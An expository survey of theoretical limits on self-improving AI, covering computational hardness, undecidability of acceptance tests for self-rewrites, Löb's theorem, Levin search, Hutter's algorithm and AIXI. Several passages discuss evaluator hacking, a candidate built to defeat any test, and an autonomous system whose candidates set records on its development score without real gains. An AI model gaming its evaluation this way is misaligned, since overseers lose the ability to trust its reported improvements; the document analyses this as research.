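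The proof turns a search problem into an attention computation. Given two lists of n strings of zeros and ones, the problem is to decide whether some pair, one string from each list, has at least t ones in the same positions. Under the hypothesis, this takes nearly n² steps when the strings are long enough. The proof makes each string a token and gives a pair with m shared ones a score of e^(Cm), with C = 2 ln n. A single pair with t shared ones then outweighs n pairs with t − 1 by a factor of n, so the output of the attention step shows whether such a pair exists. A faster way to compute attention would therefore also solve the search problem faster.

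With larger values of C, the result also covers approximate attention if every output's relative error is below a fixed percentage under 100%. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) derives further bounds for approximate attention from the same hypothesis. It also relies on a related result that finding the pair of vectors with the largest inner product takes nearly n² steps, even if the number of dimensions hardly grows with n.

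Quadratic growth in computation slows progress only mildly, since a thousand times more computing power still allows texts about 32 times as long. The bound also applies only to algorithms that are accurate on every input, and the proof uses artificial inputs. Duman Keles and colleagues also give an approximation that needs computation proportional to the length of the text, though exponential in the degree of the polynomial it uses. A lower bound for attention does not apply to other operations that might do the same job, so a self-improving system could replace attention, as human researchers have tried to do.

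Learning noisy parities is a harder problem. Each example is a random string of 1,000 bits, with a label that records whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of the positions is odd or even, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The learner has to find the subset. A guess that is wrong about a single position predicts the labels no better than a coin flip, so near-misses don't help, as in a needle-in-a-haystack search.

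Methods that learn only from averages over many examples, which is roughly how neural networks train, can't feasibly solve this problem. The labels from any two different subsets are uncorrelated, so an average measured to within one part in a thousand can give evidence about at most a million subsets. There are about 10³⁰¹ subsets, so such a method would need around 10²⁹⁵ averages. This lower bound doesn't depend on any conjecture.

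The bound covers only that type of method. If all the labels were right, a program could find the subset from a little more than 1,000 examples by solving linear equations. With 10% of the labels wrong, this works only if the program happens to pick about 1,000 examples without an error, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. There are better methods, but no known method takes polynomial time. With 100 positions instead of 1,000, the probability is about one in 38,000, and an ordinary computer could find the answer in seconds. The expected number of attempts grows exponentially, but only by a factor of about 1.11 for each added position.

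Researchers who tried to train a network on this problem would see no progress, however much computing power they added. In most AI research, by contrast, slightly better designs tend to get slightly better scores.

### Problems with no fastest program

However, in 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. For one such yes-or-no problem, whenever a program solves it in T steps, another solves it in fewer than log₂ T steps on all but finitely many inputs. A third program improves on the second by the same margin, and so on without end.

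The proof constructs such a problem by setting the correct answer for each input x = 0, 1, 2, … in order. Programs are numbered 0, 1, 2, …, and h is the sequence 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, …, in which each term is 2 to the power of the one before. For each x, the proof finds the lowest-numbered program i, up to x, that answers within h(x − i) steps and is not already on a list of rejects. It adds that program to the list and makes the correct answer for x the opposite of the one the program gave. If there is no such program, the correct answer is 0.

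A program i that solves this problem must therefore take more than h(x − i) steps on all but finitely many inputs, because otherwise the construction would eventually reject it. However, a program that contains a record of which of the programs 0 to k are ever rejected can ignore all of them when x is large enough. It then runs only the later programs, none for more than h(x − k − 1) steps. A longer record lets a program ignore more programs and so run faster, and the record can always be extended.

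The speed-ups have no practical value. The sixth term of h already has almost 20,000 digits, and the gains begin only at inputs too large for even the faster program to finish in practice. To find the next speed-up, a system would also need the next part of the record. It could run the construction and note each reject as it appeared, but it could never be certain that there were no more to come. To get the record for the first thousand programs, it would only need to know how many of them ever become rejects, which takes 10 bits. It could then run the construction until that many had appeared, though this might take longer than the universe will last.

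Blum's theorem does not apply to every problem. For search problems whose answers are quick to check, *universal search* runs all programs in parallel until one finds an answer. It is slower than the fastest program by at most a constant factor, though the constant can be enormous.

Something similar to Blum's result holds for matrix multiplication, which matters for AI. The schoolbook method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a recipe for small blocks which, applied repeatedly, brings this down to about n^2.81, and theorists have since lowered the exponent to about 2.37. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd proved in the early 1980s that for any recipe of Strassen's kind, another gives a lower exponent. But the recent record-holders are galactic algorithms, which are faster only for matrices too large for any computer to store. The gains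 people use in practice come from better routines for small sizes, such as the ones AlphaEvolve found, and from code that makes better use of the hardware.

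## Whether a program can certify that a rewrite is an improvement

A system that rewrites itself needs an acceptance test, a procedure that decides whether to adopt a proposed change. For example, a faster routine for multiplying matrices is useful only if its answers are right. An ideal test would be sound, meaning it never accepts a change that is not an improvement, and complete, meaning it never rejects one that is. Results dating back to 1936 show that no program can be both for every possible change.

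### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program doesn't always settle this, because one that is still running after a year might stop tomorrow or never. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742, states that there is no such number, so deciding whether this program ever stops would settle the conjecture.

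Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine in finite time, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Then someone could write another program, D, that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would halt if given its own text. D then runs forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". If D is given its own text, it does the opposite of H's output, so H is wrong about D.

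In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what a program computes, unless all programs have the property or none do. Playing good chess is one such property. Given any program P, one can write a new program that first runs P and then plays as a strong chess engine would. The new program plays good chess if P halts and never makes a move if P runs forever. A test that could always tell whether a program plays good chess would therefore solve the halting problem. The same argument applies to the property of being better than the current version.

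Real computers have limited memory, so a program running on one must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. Whether it halts is therefore decidable in principle. But the number of possible states of one gigabyte of memory has 2.4 billion digits, so waiting for a repeat is impractical.

Rice's theorem rules out a single test that is right about all programs, but engineers can still write a particular program so that its correctness is provable. In 2009 researchers finished a machine-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. A self-improving system could likewise consider only changes it can check.

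### A candidate that defeats any test

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to systems that rewrite themselves. A program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The current program outputs 0, so a candidate is an improvement exactly when it scores 1. The acceptance test can be any program that reads the current program and the candidate, always halts, and outputs "accept" or "reject".

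The candidate that defeats the test, q, runs the test on itself. It outputs 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if the test rejects it. The test has therefore either accepted a program that scores 0 or rejected an improvement. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can contain a copy of its own text, as q does. Zhang and colleagues use the same theorem to design a self-improving program that simulates its own source code.

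The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the techniques are classical and that their theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem when the test judges single candidates. They regard the explicit candidate as their addition, and as a formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which a system learns to pass its test without achieving the goal the test is meant to measure.

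That parallel is loose, because an evaluator hack is a bad candidate that gets accepted, whereas q is bad only because the test accepts it. A sound test would reject q and miss an improvement, but anyone could then confirm the improvement by running q. A second test that included this check would be right about q, but someone could build a new candidate from the second test's text, and so on. The theorem therefore rules out a final test but allows a series of better ones.

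Moser and colleagues show that no program can always find an improvement in a list of proposals that contains one, even if it doesn't have to judge every candidate. Their searcher reads the code that generates the list. For any such searcher, they construct a list whose first entry outputs 0 if the searcher returns it and 1 otherwise. All the other entries are copies of the current program. If the searcher returns the first entry, that entry is no better than the current program. If it returns anything else, or nothing, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

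Randomising the test doesn't help either. Suppose a randomised test always halts and is wrong about any given candidate at most a third of the time. An ordinary program could then try every possible sequence of coin tosses, add up the probabilities and give the likelier verdict, which would always be right. No ordinary program can always be right, so no such randomised test exists. Hiding the test from the proposer would make it harder to write q, but the test would still be wrong about q, and a proposer that receives enough verdicts can learn to predict them.

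Moser and colleagues say that their theorems do not constrain a test that consults a human, since a person is not a program that always halts. But human reviewers may face similar limits. If brains are approximately Turing machines, as Hassabis holds, the same construction would in principle work against a human reviewer. People also don't know whether the Goldbach program halts. Human reviewers are still useful because they know things the test leaves out, such as what the designers wanted.

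### Caps on running time

The impossibility disappears if the score has a time limit. Suppose a candidate scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the system considers at most B proposals, each generated within a fixed time. A searcher can then run each proposal for T steps and return the first one that beats the current program. It always halts, returns only improvements, and finds one whenever one exists within the limits. If T is a million and B is a thousand, it needs about a billion steps. The contrary candidate no longer works because it has to run the searcher, which in turn runs the candidate for T steps, so the candidate cannot finish in time and scores 0.

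All real systems have time limits, and undecidability does not apply to questions about what a program does within a fixed limit. But answering such a question can still take far too long. Testing a 32-bit multiplication routine on every possible pair of inputs takes 2⁶⁴ runs, or about 585 years at a billion runs per second. So even when a perfect test exists, the designer still faces the hard computational problems of the last section.

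The capped score can also rise while the score that matters falls. Moser and colleagues prove this with a chain of updates. For example, with six tasks and three updates, the original program solves all six tasks but takes longer than the cap on each. Each update makes the program solve one more task within the cap but stop solving another.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Capped score | True score |
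|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 0, 1, 2 | none | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |

A test that is perfect for the capped score accepts all three updates, and the final system can do half of what the original could. None of the candidates refers to the test or tries to exploit it. A longer time limit would expose the loss, because the original would then score 6 and every later version would score less. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest a short limit for routine decisions and an occasional check with a longer one. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposals adapted to the schedule of checks.

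The chain proves that such drift is possible but does not show how common it is. If a late answer is worthless, as it might be for a program that trades shares, the capped score is the right one and there is no drift. Still, scores do diverge from goals in practice. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, an autonomous system that spent several weeks refining a 30-billion-parameter model. Its candidates began to set records on its own development score without improving on an external measure. The system detected the mismatch and started to count such records against a candidate.

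### Tests that demand a proof

A test that rejects every rewrite is trivially sound, and one that accepts every rewrite is trivially complete. A more useful sound test accepts a rewrite only if it comes with a proof that it is better, which a fixed proof checker can verify. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful, works this way. Checking a proof takes finite time, and if the proof system proves only true statements, the test never accepts a rewrite that isn't an improvement.

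A test that accepts only provable improvements must miss some improvements. By going through all possible proofs, a program could list every pair of current program and candidate that the test would ever accept. Suppose this list contained every improvement, and take the candidate "output 1", which improves on exactly those programs that never output 1. To find out whether some program P ever outputs 1, one could run P while generating the list until either P output 1 or the pair of P and "output 1" appeared on the list. That would solve the halting problem, because any program can be altered to output 1 exactly when it halts. The list must therefore miss infinitely many improvements, since a finite number of missing pairs could be added by hand.

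Missing infinitely many programs is less serious than it sounds, because adding blank lines to one missed program produces infinitely many others. With the simple score above, every missed improvement involves a current program that runs forever but cannot be proved to do so, and nobody would keep such a program as the version to improve on.

If a score covers all inputs, the candidate can also be hard to certify. Suppose a candidate adds two numbers correctly, except that it outputs 0 if the first is an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the candidate always adds correctly. Mathematicians have checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so no test on smaller numbers would find a fault, but nobody can currently prove the program correct. An engineer would delete the exception, and few useful programs depend on open conjectures. The bigger obstacle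 for AI systems is that a proof needs an exact statement of what the system should do, and nobody has one for tasks like "give good advice".

### Trusting a successor that reasons in the same way

A system that relies on proofs faces another difficulty when it builds a successor that uses the same axioms and rules of proof, called T. The system would be justified in trusting the successor if it could prove in T that whatever T proves is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T is strong enough for arithmetic, it can prove "if T proves C, then C is true" only for statements C that it already proves. If T is consistent, some statements are not provable in it, so the system cannot prove in T that all of T's proofs can be trusted.

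Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as q does. Let S be the sentence "if T proves S, then C is true". If T proves S, then T can also prove that it proves S, by checking the proof, and can then derive C. T can carry out this reasoning about itself, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves C". Now suppose T also proves "if T proves C, then C is true". Together these give "if T proves S, then C is true", which is S. So T proves S and, by the argument above, also proves C. If C is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

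Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) applies Löb's theorem to systems that approve the construction of similar systems, which do the same in turn. Suppose a parent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, and wants to build a successor with the same rule. The parent cannot foresee everything the successor will do, especially if the successor is cleverer, so it knows only that T will have proved each of the successor's actions safe. To conclude that the actions are safe, it needs the general principle that whatever T proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent T cannot prove this principle. The paper calls this the Löbian obstacle.

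One way around this is to give the parent a stronger system, T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true. The parent can then approve a successor that uses T alone, but that successor cannot approve a copy of itself, only a program with a weaker system. A parent with a hundred such axioms, each stating that whatever the system below it proves is true, can have a hundred generations of descendants, each using a weaker system than the last.

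*Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes a different failure, the procrastination paradox, in which careless self-trust leads an agent to put off an important task forever. Suppose the agent has to press a button, but can do it on any day. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's version will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed at some point. It trusts that proof in advance and concludes that it can safely wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

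Probabilities offer a partial way around the problem. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a "loophole" in a related theorem by Alfred Tarski, which states that a consistent formal language strong enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Paul Christiano and three co-authors considered a system that gives each sentence a probability, including sentences about its own probabilities. Let R be the sentence "the system gives R a probability below 1/2". Suppose the system had exact information about its own probabilities. If it gave R a probability of 0.4, R would be true and it should have given R 1. If it gave R 0.6, R would be false and it should have given R 0. The system can avoid this contradiction by giving R exactly 1/2 while having only approximate information about its own probabilities. It can be certain that the figure lies between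 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower limits around 1/2, but not whether it is below 1/2. The post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* says their theorem shows that such a system should exist, but not how to compute it.

The obstacle remains even though real machines are finite. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. This version can also help determine whether programs that write proofs about one another will cooperate.

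The simplest remedy is for the parent to require its successor to keep the same proof checker. T can then prove that the successor acts only on proofs in T, without claiming that such proofs are always right. This requirement prevents later systems from ever adopting a better logic, but that limitation is probably minor, since nearly all the mathematics of the past century fits within one set of axioms. People also cannot prove that human reasoning is sound, yet teachers train students who surpass them.

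### What a system can know about its own abilities

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that undecidability also prevents a system from certifying how general its abilities are. The paper defines an agent's generality relative to a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a scoring method, and a budget of time and other resources. Meeting this definition depends only on an agent's behaviour, so Majumdar concludes from Rice's theorem that no program, including the agent's own, can decide the question correctly for every agent. Majumdar therefore calls plans for recursive self-improvement "ill-posed" if they require a system to certify its own generality or its successor's, but does not take this as an argument against progress in AI.

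The proof seems to have a gap, because Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's agents stay within a budget. Moser and colleagues prove that a program can compute an agent's expected score exactly if each task has a fixed number of steps, the agent has limited time for each step, and the possible actions and observations are finite in number with known probabilities. If there were infinitely many tasks with computable probabilities, a program could still approximate the score to any desired accuracy by covering almost all of the probability. At most, borderline cases would remain undecidable, such as an agent whose success rate exactly equals the pass mark.

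Exact computation is still infeasible for realistic tasks. A task with a hundred steps and ten possible observations at each step can unfold in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, so evaluators have to sample. If an agent passes all of 3,000 randomly chosen tasks, evaluators can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than one in a thousand tasks of the same kind. Majumdar is therefore right in practice that a system cannot be certain of its own generality, but it can have good evidence of it.

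*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) contains the proof Chen and colleagues report, that finite self-modification never takes a system beyond the problems it could already compute. The proof works because a universal machine could already run any rewritten version, and it also covers changes to the part of the system that does the rewriting. If the system can consult an outside source, such as a database, it stays within what is computable with the help of that source. Self-revision therefore cannot produce a system that solves the halting problem, so a system cannot make its acceptance test perfect by rewriting itself.

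This is formally a limit, but it already applies to every ordinary computer. Lu points out that it sets no quantitative limit on practical improvement. For example, an agent that keeps adding answers to a stored table can answer an endlessly growing range of questions quickly, though it still can't solve any problem that was uncomputable before. Chen and colleagues infer that "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are different claims. That is true if "unboundedly" means going beyond what computers can compute, but Good's argument never required that.

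Lu also considers when a learner can be certain that it no longer needs its teacher. Suppose the teacher answers yes to a number if a hidden selection of its last three binary digits contains an odd number of ones. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, which end in 011, 101 and 110, and the teacher answers no, yes and yes. Two rules fit these replies. One uses the last two digits and the other uses only the third from last, and they disagree about the number 1. The question about 6 gave the learner no new information, because its answer followed from the other two. Asking about 1, 2 and 4 instead would have settled every future case.

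This certainty depends on knowing in advance that the rule is of this kind, and Lu proves that no general procedure can extract such knowledge from arbitrary programs. Certainty is also hard to reach when the learner cannot choose its questions. In one of Lu's experiments, 1% of the questions came from the full range of inputs and the rest from a narrower set. A learner that stopped once a statistical check put its error rate below 2% could stop relying on the teacher in 91% of trials, compared with only 5% for a learner that waited until the answers determined the rule completely. The first learner's error never exceeded the limit.

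### Improving without certificates

Apart from Lu's distant ceiling, these theorems limit only what can be guaranteed, and improvement can continue without guarantees. Natural selection works without any certificate that a change is an improvement. By a standard approximation in population genetics, a new mutation that gives its carrier 1% more offspring has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population. The other 98% or so of such mutations are lost by chance, and some harmful mutations spread in smaller populations, yet natural selection produced human brains. Engineers also improved steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory of them in 1824.

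An unreliable test slows improvement. Suppose one proposal in ten makes a system 1% better, the other nine make it 1% worse, and the test judges each proposal correctly 95% of the time. After 1,000 proposals the system is about 64% better than at the start, compared with 170% for a perfect test. If only one proposal in a hundred is an improvement, the same test leaves the system about a third worse, because it accepts more harmful changes than good ones. If each proposal must pass the test twice, and the errors are independent, the system ends up about 7% better, compared with 10% for a perfect test. The test therefore has to become more accurate as improvements become rarer. Repeating it does not help against a proposal that exploits a flaw in the test, because that proposal will pass both times.

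Guarantees matter most when a single mistake could be disastrous. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of introducing a fatal flaw that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such flaw in a million rewrites is 63%. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a risk of about one in a hundred million for each rewrite. Testing could establish this with 95% confidence only if each new version completed about 300 million trials without a failure. A proof would make these trials unnecessary, but only for flaws that someone had thought to define.

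## Searching all programs: Levin search, Hutter's algorithm and AIXI

A system that cannot prove which changes are improvements can still find some by testing programs. Theorists have designed procedures that try every possible program. On large enough problems, no other method beats these procedures by more than a constant factor. If these procedures were practical, a self-improving system would have almost nothing left to discover about how to search.

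### Levin search

Leonid Levin, one of the discoverers of NP-completeness, published universal search in 1973. He recalls that Kolmogorov's work on complexity excited him, and that he noticed similar constructions give any search problem an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor. This works only for problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding the prime factors of a number.

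Levin search works in phases. Each phase has a time limit T, and every program of l bits runs for 2^(−l)·T steps. If T is 1,024, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps, a 10-bit program gets one, and longer programs have to wait. If no program outputs a correct answer, T doubles and the next phase begins. Useless programs do no harm, because the check rejects wrong answers and the time limit stops programs that would run forever. (The time shares add up to at most T only if no program is the beginning of a longer one, so the programs have to be in a code with that property.)

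If some program of l bits can find an answer and check it in t steps, Levin search succeeds once its step budget T reaches 2^l·t. The whole search takes at most 4·2^l·t steps.

The factor 2^l depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the problem. If there is a fast, undiscovered method of factoring, Levin search already runs it, and is slower than that method by the same factor on a 600-digit number as on a 60-digit one. If P = NP, Levin search is already a polynomial-time method of finding a satisfying assignment for any formula that has one.

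But the factor is enormous. The table shows how long the search takes on a machine that does 10¹⁸ steps a second, about the speed of the largest supercomputers.

| Length of the solution program | It runs for 1 step | It runs for a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 1.2 seconds | 13 days |
| 80 bits | 14 days | 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | 40,000 years | 40 billion years |
| 120 bits | 42 billion years | 42 quadrillion years |

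A hundred bits is about twelve characters of plain text, and hardly any useful program is that short. In the same time, a machine a thousand times faster could search programs little more than one character longer.

A better schedule probably can't remove the exponential factor. Suppose a universal method took time polynomial in l and t, instead of 2^l·t. For any satisfiable formula with n variables, some program slightly longer than n bits prints a satisfying setting in about n steps. The method would find this program in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. Levin search takes about 2ⁿ steps to find it, which is no better than trying every setting.

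### Hutter's search through proofs

Levin search cannot be faster than the check on its answers, so it is a poor fit for problems where checking is slow. Marcus Hutter found a way around this in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002). *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes the main idea as a search through all proofs in a formal system instead of all programs. Hutter's method starts from any correct program for a problem, however slow, such as the schoolbook method of multiplying matrices.

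Three processes run side by side. The first spends 10% of the time going through all proofs in order of length. When it finds a proof that a program always gives the same answers as the slow one and finishes within a stated time bound, it adds the program and its bound to a list. The second, also with 10% of the time, calculates each listed bound for the current input. The third uses the remaining 80% to run the program with the lowest bound so far, for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, switching whenever one with a lower bound turns up.

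For every program p on which such a proof exists, the total time on an input x is at most

5·t(x) + d·s(x) + c

where t(x) is the proven time bound of p, s(x) is the time it takes to compute that bound, and c and d depend on p but not on x. The 5 comes from the doubling. The run that succeeds is at most twice as long as the bound, so all runs together take at most 4t steps, and at 80% of the machine's time that costs 4t/0.8 = 5t. If there were a provable way to multiply matrices in about n² log n steps, Hutter's algorithm would take at most about five times as long on large enough matrices, although nobody has found such a method. Blum's speed-up theorem doesn't apply, because the algorithm ignores programs that come without a proof.

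The constant c, roughly 40·2^(L+1)·L² steps for a proof L bits long, makes the algorithm useless in practice. A proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, takes around 10³⁰⁹ steps. By comparison, the proof for seL4, the operating-system kernel mentioned earlier, has about 200,000 lines. Hutter adds that his theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems, and "design a better AI system" is usually poorly specified.

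Hutter also proves that the fastest program for a function is among the shortest programs that provably compute it, since a longer program can save only a fixed number of steps. But that number can be 10³⁰⁹. In practice, nearly all the value of a better program comes from smaller constants, which the theorem leaves out, and a self-improving system would gain by reducing them. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite", and calls both Levin's and Hutter's methods academic exercises because constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ "do not even make sense within this universe".

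### AIXI and its cost per action

Hutter's algorithm needs an exact statement of the problem, but an AI system may have to act in a world it knows nothing about. Hutter designed an ideal agent for this case, AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. AIXI combines the universal prior with planning m steps ahead, and chooses the action aₜ that achieves the maximum in

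max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each max is over the possible actions, and the Σ after it is over the observations and rewards that could follow. The last Σ is over the programs q that, given the agent's actions, would produce everything the agent has received so far and then the future being considered.

Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has received, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer, or 80% of the total. AIXI can pull one of two levers and looks one step ahead. Under the shorter program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. Under the longer program, the right lever gives 3 and the left gives nothing. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left lever and 0.6 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left. If the right lever gave 5 under the longer program, its expected reward would be 1.0 and AIXI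 would pull it instead.

No computer can run AIXI, because that would require solving the halting problem. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, constructed a computable version, AIXItl, which he proved superior to any other agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t steps per action. The basic idea, from *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, is to run every program of up to l bits for t steps before each action, and to use the best output. Because it is hard to tell which output is best, AIXItl relies on proofs and picks the program with the highest provable lower bound on its future reward.

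Each action takes on the order of t·2^l steps. If l is 100 and t is a billion, one action takes about 40 trillion years on the machine in the table above. AIXItl also outperforms only agents that use about 2^l times less computation than it does. A company deciding how to spend its computing budget needs to know which agent is best when all of them get the same hardware, and AIXItl's optimality does not establish that.

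### How a bad universal machine ruins AIXI

The universal prior depends on the choice of universal machine. For prediction, changing the machine adds only a fixed number of errors, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

They start from an ordinary universal prior and any computable way of behaving, for example "always pull the left lever". They then add a world that matches the ordinary prior's predictions as long as the agent pulls the left lever, but gives no further reward once it does anything else. The new prior gives this world a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2. If ε is 0.01, the agent gives the punishing world a probability of 99%. If average reward lies between 0 and 1, deviating is then worth at most 0.0099. So AIXI keeps pulling the left lever as long as its expected average reward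 under the ordinary prior is above 0.01. It never receives evidence against the punishing world, because that world and the ordinary prior give the same predictions for an agent that always pulls left.

Leike and Hutter's machine hardly differs from an ordinary one by the usual measure, since any program for the ordinary machine runs on it with about 7 extra bits. A predictor using it would make only about 7 extra errors, but AIXI can lose nearly all its reward. In one of their examples, a prior of this kind makes AIXI predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than random guessing. An AIXI that looks only one step ahead avoids this problem, because the threat of later punishment doesn't affect it. For some choices of machine, "do nothing" is very nearly the most intelligent policy, by a measure that averages an agent's rewards over all computable worlds. *Nonparametric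 General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

These machines are contrived, with the bad behaviour built in on purpose. But nobody has found a principled way to single out a natural machine. One attempt weighted each machine by how easily other machines can simulate it, but it failed because no consistent set of weights exists. Extra exploration is a partial remedy, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends. An agent that sometimes tries actions in order to learn from them can, on average over time, approach the best possible behaviour on any machine. But Leike and Hutter point out that such an agent must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard of optimal behaviour by falling into a trap, because nothing it does after that could improve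 its results.

Prediction therefore has a theoretical optimum that holds, up to a constant, for any choice of reference machine, but there is no such optimum for action. This weakens any argument that a system must reach a fixed limit as it approaches the ideal agent, because the ideal agent for one prior can be among the worst for another.

### What researchers built

Schmidhuber tried to shrink Levin's constant by letting the search learn from one task to the next. His algorithm, OOPS, spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one and the other half on new programs. These programs can reuse earlier solutions and change how likely the search is to try each instruction next.

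He tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,073,741,823 for thirty. The search had 73 instructions to choose from, most of them irrelevant to the puzzle. After a week on a personal computer, it had not solved the puzzle for more than three disks.

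Schmidhuber then started OOPS on an easier task, writing n ones followed by n twos, for n up to 30. After about 0.3 days it found a short program that calls itself and solves all thirty cases. About three days later it found a Hanoi program that also calls itself and works for any number of disks. OOPS solved every case up to thirty disks, and the whole run took four days. At the time, planning programs that searched through sequences of moves tended to fail above fifteen disks.

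The final program has ten instructions. The first three raise the probability of the instructions in the earlier solution, and the other seven solve the problem. Without the first three, the seven had a probability of about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, equivalent to a length of 44 bits, and the search would have taken years. With them, the whole program had a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹, equivalent to 33 bits. Schmidhuber puts the speed-up at a factor of about a thousand.

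This is a small but real case of a system improving its own search and benefiting from the improvement. But Schmidhuber chose the training task, gave the system instructions designed for the puzzles, and raised their probabilities by hand. He warns that a badly chosen sequence of tasks can take more time than it saves. The run contains only one large improvement to the search, so it doesn't show whether a long series of them would speed up or slow down. Without such improvements, even a computer as massive as the Sun, working at the physical limits of computation, would be limited to finding short programs. Schmidhuber estimates that within a minute it could find a new 200-bit program that runs for 10²⁰ steps, but that a 300-bit one would remain out of reach for centuries.

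*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes an agent built on the same plan as AIXI, but with both of AIXI's impossible parts replaced. The agent averages over all rules of a simple kind instead of all programs. These rules predict the next bit from up to the last 96 bits of the agent's history, and simpler rules get more weight. The agent also samples some possible futures instead of considering every one. The table shows what it needed to play eight small games at or near the best possible level on a workstation with eight processor cores.

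| Game | Moves of experience | Simulated futures per move | Seconds per move | Average reward per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
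| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

In rock-paper-scissors the opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, which happens a third of the time, and then to play paper. The random rounds average zero, and a quarter of all rounds are certain wins with paper, so the best possible average is 0.25. The agent achieved this without knowing the rules. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the best possible average against its opponent there is 1/18, or about 0.06. The agent reached that too, although it took five million moves.

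Veness and colleagues also tested the agent on a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which it could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to find food, avoid walls and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. The agent is practical because it gives up AIXI's generality and predicts with simple rules. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound, because its rules would need a prohibitive amount of experience to predict them.

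### Replacing length with a learned probability

Levin's bound does not depend on measuring programs by their length. If the search gives each program p a probability P(p), and runs it for P(p)·T steps in each phase, it finds a program that takes t steps at a cost of about

t / P(p)

Ordinary Levin search sets P(p) = 2^(−l), where l is the length of p in bits. A model trained on problems that people have already solved can assign useful programs a much higher probability than this.

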